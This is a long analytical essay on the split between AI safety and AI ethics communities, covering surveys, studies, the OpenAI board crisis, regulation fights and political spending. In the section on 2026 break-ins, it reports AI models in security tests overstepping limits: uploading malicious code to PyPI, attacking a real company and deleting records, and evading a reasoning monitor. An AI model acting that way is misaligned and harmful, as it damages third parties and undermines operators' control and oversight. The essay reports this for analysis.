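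However, the labels make the figure hard to interpret. A paper's keywords count towards the label of each co-author, so co-authors tend to end up in the same category however they see themselves. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this. Also, 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. No link can join a purely safety author to a purely ethics author, because the paper they shared would make at least one of them mixed. The cross-links must therefore involve mixed authors, whom the calculation seems to have assigned to one side or the other. It is therefore misleading for Roytburg and Miller to say that four-fifths of collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one subject. But a single ethics keyword in a career of safety papers is enough to make an author mixed, so the 51% probably exaggerates how many people work in both fields.

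The paper's claim about bridges between the fields is weaker. Its abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections to just 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors. Of the shortest chains of co-authors leading from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, 88.1% pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%. Most chains in a network like this run through a few prolific people, so the result has little to do with the divide. The length of the chains is better evidence of a gap. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The two fields are further apart than they would be by chance, but only moderately.

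### Silence and hostility in print

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how papers in each field treat the other. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, some from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how directly the paper discussed the other field's positions or the tension between the two fields, and the integration score measured how far it combined the concerns of both. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high divides the papers into four groups. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

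| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High engagement** | Confrontation: 32 papers | Bridging: 59 papers |
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 3,373 papers (95.4%) | Coexistence: 72 papers |

Papers that contain little or nothing about the other field are about a hundred times as common as papers that are hostile to it. Among the ethics papers, 25% mention the other field somewhere, usually in passing, as do 40% of the safety papers. This lack of discussion doesn't have to mean that anyone is refusing to talk. Someone testing whether an image classifier can withstand tampering has little reason to discuss wrongful arrests.

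Attacks on the other side appear in 1.48% of ethics papers (about 26) and 0.34% of safety papers (about six). This fits Häggström's impression that demands for the other side to step back come mostly from AI ethics. But the ethics conferences welcome critical essays, while much of the safety collection is engineering, which leaves little room for polemic. The study also excluded social media and forums such as LessWrong, where safety researchers do much of their arguing, so it can't show that they are more tolerant in general.

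Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores on 272 papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if persuaded, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. People who have just read an argument for an answer are more likely to accept it, so the later figures overstate the model's accuracy. The check also covered only 100 of the disengaged papers. If the model misplaced 1% of that group, another 34 papers belong elsewhere in the table, which is more than the total number of confrontations it found. The small counts are rough, but no plausible error would overturn the main result.

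In the 59 bridging papers, the two groups' research overlaps mostly on the subject of values. About 31% of these papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. The bridging papers on moral reasoning often apply a safety technique to an ethical question, such as whose values a chatbot should follow. None of the bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack, a subject of one in five disengaged papers.

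### What counts as evidence

The two groups may disagree less about which harms are serious than about how to study them. *Studying People to Study AI* asked 93 safety and ethics researchers to rate four possible harms, including biased decisions, the loss of human skills and human extinction. People with technical, social-science and governance backgrounds largely agreed on how severe each risk was. But social researchers considered studies with human participants, such as trying out a safeguard on users, much more useful than automated tests. Technical researchers shared this preference less strongly, and they collaborated least with other disciplines. One of them suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers. A social researcher complained that colleagues obsessed with scale forget how much they can learn from ten people.

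The sample probably overstates the agreement. Most participants came through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, and 77 of the 93 identified with more than one research area.

Evidence about harms that have not happened is harder to agree on, since there are no victims to interview. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that nobody can prove or disprove such scenarios, only judge how plausible they are. Some of the papers deserve the criticism, including one that predicted AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". But the reviewers searched academic databases for phrases such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI", which finds essays about catastrophe but misses many experiments on how models behave. Their search also ended in September 2024, before the most relevant results came out.

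Some people in AI safety make a similar complaint about their own field. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Common criticisms of their own movement were that it relied too heavily on theoretical argument and was too insular. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned machine takes over, and two explicitly rejected it.

### Whose harm comes first

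*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers, who were asked in the summer of 2024 which one thing about AI worried them most. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, which O'Donovan and colleagues present as a corrective to the priorities of AI safety. But only 4.5% named bias, so neither camp's best-known concern is what AI researchers worry about most. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%), which gives some support to Kate Crawford's 2016 suggestion that people notice the dangers that could affect them.

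Asking people about their greatest worry doesn't show how many of them also take lesser worries seriously. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half put the probability at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought the questions promoted the idea that AI is an existential threat. The two surveys are compatible, since someone could think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation. But each reflects the interests of the people who designed it. AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, while O'Donovan and colleagues work in science and technology studies, one of the fields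 that AI ethics grew out of.

A larger study put both groups' concerns on the same scale. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts estimated that 18 of the risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

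Assuming practical precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentrated power. Safety advocates talk most about the first two and critics about the other three. The experts also judged that users and the public are most exposed to the risks, while developers and governments are most responsible for reducing them. Critics have long made a similar point about accountability.

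These forecasts are less alarming than they sound, because a single severe hurricane can do $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues warn that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. The panel may also have attracted people who were already comfortable considering both sets of risks together. It included Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who had argued in 2019 against dividing the debate.

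People who agree on a list of risks can still disagree about which to address first. Risk managers usually rank dangers by multiplying the size of a loss by its probability. Estimates of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Estimates this far apart can be used to justify almost any ranking. Critics can therefore continue to prioritize harms that have already occurred, while safety advocates prioritize harms that would be irreversible.

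### How capable AI will become

Those two estimates come from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that users could control, and people in the other saw future AI as an agent that users might not be able to control. The table gives each group's average agreement with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

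| Statement | Safety researchers | Other academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

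Only about one in ten of the people invited to take the survey replied, and the figures for safety researchers come from about ten people, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The survey also had no category for AI ethics, so it compares safety researchers with their technical colleagues, not with their critics.

Still, the disagreements over capability and control are large. Field suggests that sceptics are often unfamiliar with the arguments. About 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to Bostrom's point that most goals would give a machine reason to protect itself. The least worried experts knew the least about such concepts, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about them, so the worry may have come first.

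The larger survey found a similar pattern. Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than other researchers to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% compared with 10%). They were also more likely to name privacy (5% compared with 2%), which is some evidence against the view that expecting powerful AI makes people forget present harms.

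Most of these answers predate the results of 2026, which contradicted the claim that such systems could do little, a claim the comparison with parrots had encouraged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite another argument from the ethics literature, that fears of losing control assume abilities that the systems in use often lack. Many products on sale in 2022 did lack them, and some products still don't do what their sellers promise. But the argument is no longer a reason to dismiss the most advanced models. In 2026 Anthropic's models found a new way to attack encryption standards, and several broke into real organisations' computers, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours.

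People who called the danger "speculative" often doubted both that anyone could build a machine capable of doing great damage by its own actions and that such a machine would act against its operators' wishes in ways they could not stop. The results of 2026 remove much of the first doubt, which makes "speculative" a weaker objection, but they do not establish how likely operators are to lose control. A chess program can beat every human player without threatening anyone. A critic can still argue that companies will manage to monitor and contain their models, but that claim needs different evidence from the claim that the models are incompetent.

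### The break-ins of 2026

Some of that evidence emerged by accident during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published that September, added a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute also reported a case from its own tests, in which testers had deliberately given a model internet access.

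Anthropic's four incidents all happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model tries to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the code, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.

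In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on those statements. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model mention possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued its task recklessly. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

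These incidents combine features of "present-day harm" and "future risk". They harmed real organisations, and the causes included an ordinary mistake by identifiable companies, so a court or regulator could deal with them now. Critics can reasonably object that Anthropic tested dangerous software with its usual safeguards switched off and put strangers at risk. But the incidents also resemble what safety researchers feared, because a machine kept pursuing its task well beyond what its operators intended. Wiener warned of much the same thing in 1960. Disconnecting the tests from the internet would have prevented the break-ins, as Anthropic acknowledges, but it would not have changed how the models behaved once they were connected.

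The incidents are weaker evidence that machines will seek power. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with one another or tried to hide what they had done. One model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, although it carried on in most of the reruns. More troublingly, a monitoring system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour raised no alarm when tested on the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. Nearly all these findings come from Anthropic, which built the models and has agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

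## What alliances did the split produce in politics?

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm later campaigned against SB 1047, published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that attacked both groups and made little distinction between them. He complained of a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, and listed "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among its names. The British magazine Prospect quotes him accusing people who hold such ideas of a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and more suffering.

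### Accelerationists

Andreessen had borrowed from a movement that began on Twitter in late 2022 and called itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted under the name Beff Jezos. He argued that people should follow the "will of the universe" towards civilisations that capture and use ever more energy. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, describes how investors spread a simpler version of this idea, with three practical objections to regulation. Governments could use the rules to control people, large firms could use them against small ones, and every delay would postpone benefits such as new medicines. (Justen works for a journalism centre funded by Coefficient Giving, which is also a main funder of AI safety.)

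The argument about delay is the most serious of the three, because if AI were about to save many lives, a pause would let people die. Suppose AI would prevent a million deaths a year. A one-year pause would then result in a million deaths, while extinction would kill about eight billion people. On average, the pause would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Even someone who fears AI only slightly will readily believe that it could. Accelerationists reply that a pause would not lower the chance at all, or would raise it by letting a less careful country take the lead. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether a pause would work than about the value of human life.

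Fewer people have called themselves e/acc since 2024, but Justen thinks the movement's ideas survive among the technology investors who support President Trump. Opposing the accelerationists did not immediately unite safety advocates and ethicists. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* jokes that future historians will struggle to follow the quarrel, because ethicists mistake safety advocates for accelerationists and accelerationists mistake them for ethicists. Both mistakes have some basis, since safety advocates agree with accelerationists that AI will soon be extremely powerful and with ethicists that it should be regulated.

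### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, a month after the manifesto, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four directors made the decision, including Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy and had joined the board in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky left it.

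More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman came back, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. The employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, since the company had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued it at about $86 billion. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter. Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever, Toner and one other director left the board.

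Many commentators described the crisis as a fight between "boomers", who wanted to release AI quickly, and "doomers", who feared it. Helfrich, an ethicist at Edinburgh who belonged to neither camp, argued in *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’* that both were wrong to believe artificial general intelligence was close, and that the public should focus on gig workers, biased models and water use instead.

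Later evidence fits the boomer-and-doomer story poorly. A law firm hired by the reconstituted board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner gave a different emphasis that May, saying Altman had repeatedly withheld information, including about safety procedures, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In both accounts, the quarrel was about whether the directors could oversee him.

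The crisis damaged the safety movement's strategy of influencing AI labs from within more than it damaged the movement's ideas. Open Philanthropy had sought a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017 for this purpose. The board had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but employees and an investor reversed its decision to do so in less than a week. In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led a team working on how to control superhuman AI, left the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. After that, insiders who feared catastrophe could no longer assume that a position inside a lab gave them control over it.

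### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's budget bill. The clause would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill by one vote. In the Senate, supporters of the clause tied it to federal broadband money, so states that regulated AI would risk losing that money.

The opposition joined people from the far ends of American politics who agreed on almost nothing else, so Justen calls it a "horseshoe coalition". It included former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and Senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul on the right, and Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren on the left. Greene had voted for the bill and then said she hadn't known the clause was in it. Some Republicans wanted to defend the authority of the states, while others wanted to protect children,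 or musicians whose voices AI could imitate.

AI ethics groups and safety groups both opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified against it to a House committee, and organisations concerned with catastrophic risk lobbied senators to remove it. The labs disagreed about state regulation. Dario Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that the ban was "far too blunt an instrument", whereas OpenAI had asked the government in March to shield developers from the states' differing rules. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

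Like the campaign against nuclear tests, the alliance worked because one thing threatened every member's cause. The ban on state AI laws would have blocked both Colorado's law on discrimination and California's bill on catastrophic risk. Its opponents only had to agree that states should be free to pass AI laws, not on what those laws should contain.

That also left the coalition able only to defeat bills. When the ban's supporters tried in November to put similar language into the annual defence bill, more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against it, and the attempt failed. In December, Trump instead issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold broadband money from states with burdensome ones. Bannon called it "entirely unenforceable". He had a point, because an order cannot repeal a state's law and the government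 would have to persuade a court. But the threat of a lawsuit may discourage a state from passing a law, and the coalition had no way to stop the order because it didn't need a vote in Congress.

### The call to ban superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a shorter and more drastic demand. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing AI that would greatly outperform all people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban was to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that such AI could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

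The institute had looked for signers well beyond computing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, who had served in the White House under Presidents Obama and Biden, also signed, along with former Irish president Mary Robinson, Prince Harry, and a priest who had advised the Vatican on AI. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, but no head of a leading lab did.

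This alliance was wider than the one behind the 2023 letters, and its members had to agree on less. Bannon could sign because he distrusted technology billionaires, and Hinton because he feared losing control of machines. The conditions for ending the ban were vague enough to suit both, but difficult to meet, because researchers can hardly show that a machine is controllable without building something close to it. No major government has adopted the ban.

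Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who had strongly objected to the pause letter, were not among the prominent signers. Their published views make the reason fairly clear. Asking for a ban on superintelligence implies that companies might really build it, and Gebru and Bender regard that belief as part of the industry's advertising. They could oppose the ban on state laws without accepting it.

The AI Now Institute has set out a strategy that could appeal both to people who expect superintelligence and to people who think it a fantasy. It urges campaigners to treat AI as a fight about power rather than progress, to organise workers, and to pursue a "zero-trust" policy agenda, which relies on enforceable rules instead of companies' promises. A safety advocate might still object that workers' bargaining power does little to prevent an AI system escaping its developers' control.

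### Rival money in the midterms

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to influence elections but cannot give money to candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the November 2026 elections, each with one committee for Republicans and another for Democrats. The figures below come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

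| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Began** | August 2025, with about $100 million | Some months later, to oppose Leading the Future |
| **Prominent backers** | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna | Dario Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic, through a related non-profit |
| **Aims** | Light regulation, and one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
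| **Spending on Alex Bores** | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Anthropic gave the non-profit millions of dollars on condition that it spend none of the money on elections. That keeps Anthropic's money out of campaigns, but the gift may free up other donors' money for campaigns because it pays for the ally's other work.

Bores, a New York state assemblyman, had co-written the state's law on frontier AI and was running for Congress. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, explains that the industry's committees meant to punish lawmakers who pushed for state rules, which made Bores an obvious target. According to Sledge's analysis of campaign filings, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, 42% of it to support or oppose Bores. In June he came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.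 Public First had spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future had spent opposing him.

Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The model for this approach was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how such a committee makes itself look powerful. Fairshake could say that it backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. But its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourite, and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Spending on favourites earns their gratitude and raises the success rate, but it seldom changes who sits in Congress.

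The AI committees mostly lost when they took risks. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost, though that may have had more to do with a bad year for Republicans than with AI. In total, the AI committees spent $79 million on 68 seats. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

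The contest between Leading the Future and Public First doesn't match the division between safety and ethics. Founders and executives of AI companies paid for both networks, so voters who wanted stronger rules and also distrusted the companies had no network of their own. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, describes committees modelled on Fairshake as "corporate supremacist". His complaint applies most clearly to Leading the Future, but a critic who thinks companies should not choose their own regulators also has reason to worry about Public First, even when its candidates are better.

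The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, and that he had started an AI super PAC himself. Safety donors do pay for advocacy. But on election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. They were voting about buildings near their homes, so it is hard to attribute the results to essays about superintelligence.

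### Protesters and ordinary supporters

For years few people in AI safety tried to win over the public. Most preferred to talk to researchers, executives and officials, partly because they feared that publicity would set off a race to build the technology they were worried about. Transformer points out that Nick Bostrom's best-seller had set off something like that race. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, compared the result to a world where people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three largest oil companies.

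Some activists had broken with this approach by 2023. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI that year to demand an international halt to the most powerful systems, and Holly Elmore set up an American branch. Their protests have stayed small. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, marched to Anthropic's office in San Francisco with a group called Stop the AI Race. One of their demands was that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else did. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke there, although his institute had long treated public persuasion as a distraction.

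On 10 April someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. The police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk and posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI and most people in AI safety condemned the attack at once, but many people on social media cheered. Within days the police arrested two more people, with no reported connection to the first, for shooting at the house. Qureshi's introduction to an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun that June also mentions gunfire at the home of a politician who had supported a data centre. The attacks are poor evidence about either movement's members, but they made organisers more careful about their language. The Center for AI Safety had already parted with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings emerged of him talking about burning down the labs. He said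 he regretted the words.

Sherman and others argue that safety advocates have neglected the people most likely to support them. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the group Humans First, thinks hundreds of people will turn out over jobs, surveillance, children or data centres, but not over extinction. He calls those worries symptoms, and says the disease is a small number of billionaires who answer to nobody. Gebru could agree with nearly all of that. His view also helps explain why Bernie Sanders, who has campaigned against billionaires for decades, went to meet Yudkowsky and Soares in Berkeley in February 2026.

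The commentator Anton Leicht thinks this would be a mistake. A movement that takes up every complaint about AI may drop existential risk, the complaint fewest people share. In a 2025 survey, it ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Leicht also doubts that popular demands, such as a halt to data centres, make good policy. In his view, the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and it could lose both through a clumsy popular campaign.

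Local opponents of data centres beat the industry in nearly every ballot measure, and no campaign against superintelligence has been as successful. But a company that cannot build in one county can build in another, so local victories may make AI more expensive without making it safer.

Critics in AI ethics were better prepared for this kind of politics, since Gebru and Bender's 2021 paper on large language models had raised the issue of their energy use. Justen describes how people who study bias have merged into a broader left-leaning opposition that also objects to AI's use of water, electricity and copyrighted work. He finds that its members tend to dislike AI products more than safety advocates do. Safety advocates may fear that AI will end the world, but they often enjoy using it. An alliance between the two groups would have to overcome this difference in taste as well as their different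 beliefs.

### Two appeals from the safety side

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed and published *Pacing the Frontier*, and the number of signers later rose to 1,171. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

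Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the signers wanted the option of slowing down to exist in case it was needed. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Laura Weidinger of Google, who also signed, is known for cataloguing the social harms of language models, including discrimination. She wrote that the technology should serve "the public interest", a phrase either camp might use.

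Employees may take a risk when they ask a government to restrain their employer, but the risk is smaller if the employer agrees. The letter did not commit the companies to anything, and was more useful as a public record that many of the people closest to the technology thought a slowdown might become necessary. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, gave this as his reason for signing. He added that labs should start designing the arrangements voluntarily, before the government got involved.

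Four months later, a different group of people who feared uncontrolled AI attacked Anthropic, one of the companies that had endorsed the letter. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape control while racing "to build it first". The statement said Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

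Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists three charges that the centre made in support.

- Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, but presents this to investors as one of its main advantages.
- In February 2026 it weakened its safety policy by dropping its commitments to pause on its own.
- It has lobbied to weaken bills on AI safety.

The second charge is the strongest, and it bears directly on the employees' letter. A company that no longer promises to stop alone has good reason to ask that everyone stop together. Anthropic's supporters can say this is realistic, because a careful lab that pauses by itself gives the lead to a careless one. Its accusers can answer that a promise made to win trust should be kept even when it becomes hard to keep, or it meant little to begin with. The third charge is only partly true. Anthropic did get SB 1047 narrowed, and its own draft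 bill was weak, but it ended up closer to supporting SB 1047 than its main competitors did, and it endorsed SB 53.

The signers say on their website that they singled out Anthropic, though its rivals are in the same race, because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company and profits from that reputation. That is a reason to hold Anthropic to its word. But singling it out does harm if other companies conclude that the safest course is to promise nothing.

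Anthropic had divided the safety movement well before this. Justen describes two groups. People around Yudkowsky see Anthropic as another company advancing a dangerous technology, and a hypocritical one. Those around Coefficient Giving think it is a cautious company that can do research at the frontier and set a standard for others. The second group also has financial and family ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in January 2025. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had a stake worth more than $500 million, which they reportedly moved into a separate non-profit that year. These ties are a reason to look for people without them who reached the same favourable view, though they don't show that the view is wrong.

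### Who signed against Anthropic

"People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," said Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The list of signatories on the statement's website supports his claim. Soares, Max Tegmark and the leaders of PauseAI signed, and so did Verdon, the founder of e/acc. Émile Torres, who had grouped all of their movements under the acronym TESCREAL, also signed, as did Thomas Metzinger, who had complained about industry influence on European ethics guidelines. Other signatories include Roman Yampolskiy, who considers an AI catastrophe almost certain, and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer a survey about the risk.

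People who disagree about AI risk could sign the statement because its first sentence reports only that Anthropic warns of AI escaping control. Signers who believe the warning can accuse the company of recklessness, and those who don't can accuse it of dishonest advertising. Both accusations are that the company's words do not match its conduct. The statement is therefore a boundary object, something different groups can share while interpreting it differently, as "AI safety" once was. Wording this loose would be much less useful for drafting a law.

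Some scholars and campaigners concerned with present-day harms did sign, including Rumman Chowdhury, who used to run Twitter's machine learning ethics team; Simone Browne, who studies surveillance and race; and Meetali Jain, whose organisation brings lawsuits over harm from technology. The heads of the Authors Guild and other creative campaigns also signed. But the site's list does not include Gebru, Bender, Buolamwini or the leaders of AI Now. They may have had many reasons, but an obvious one is that the organiser had also written the 2023 sentence about extinction, which their colleagues had called hype.

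Several signers had commercial interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes AI models that compete with Anthropic's, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Hendrycks has advised xAI for a symbolic salary of one dollar. These interests deserve the same scrutiny as Anthropic's, but they are unlikely to explain why a retired mathematician signed.

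The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the centre joined "a rare coalition", but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in *AISN #86* that the centre led the effort. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed. Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

### Europe and China

The same division exists in the European Union, but one law had to address both sides' concerns. In April 2023, weeks after the quarrel over the pause letter, AI Now, Gebru and dozens of other researchers urged the EU not to leave general-purpose AI out of its AI Act. The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying for the same thing. France, Germany and Italy resisted strict rules that autumn, partly to protect European start-ups. The final Act regulates uses such as hiring and policing, where discrimination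 is the main concern, and also requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess "systemic risks", including loss of control. In China, a framework published by a government standards committee in September 2024 lists both discrimination and AI that escapes human control. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, helped write ethical principles for AI and also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. China seems to have no public feud like the American one, but this is weak evidence of agreement because Chinese critics cannot campaign freely against their government or the companies it favours.

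### Do "insiders" and "critics" still describe the field?

Even in 2023, some observers saw more than two sides. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) distinguished people worried about the far future, people alarmed by chatbots and fake videos already in use, and a third group motivated by revenue or national security. McQue's guide for American public radio, published in September 2026, goes further, presenting a range of competing voices. The four people in its lead picture are a good test of the older division into insiders and critics. Amodei runs a lab and Sacks is a technology investor, so both are insiders or close to it, while Gebru and Bannon are critics.

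Whether someone was an industry insider did not predict their position on state AI regulation or superintelligence. Of the two insiders, Sacks promoted a ten-year federal ban on states regulating AI, and Amodei opposed it. Bannon also opposed the ban, as did Gebru's allies at AI Now. The critics disagree about superintelligence, because Bannon wants it prohibited and Gebru thinks the idea is a fantasy.

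Insiders and critics differ more clearly on whom to trust. Amodei thinks the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders, while his critics, from PauseAI to Torres, do not want any private company to hold that much power, however careful it is. Even here the division is not sharp, because more than a thousand employees have now said publicly that competition prevents their own companies from slowing down alone.
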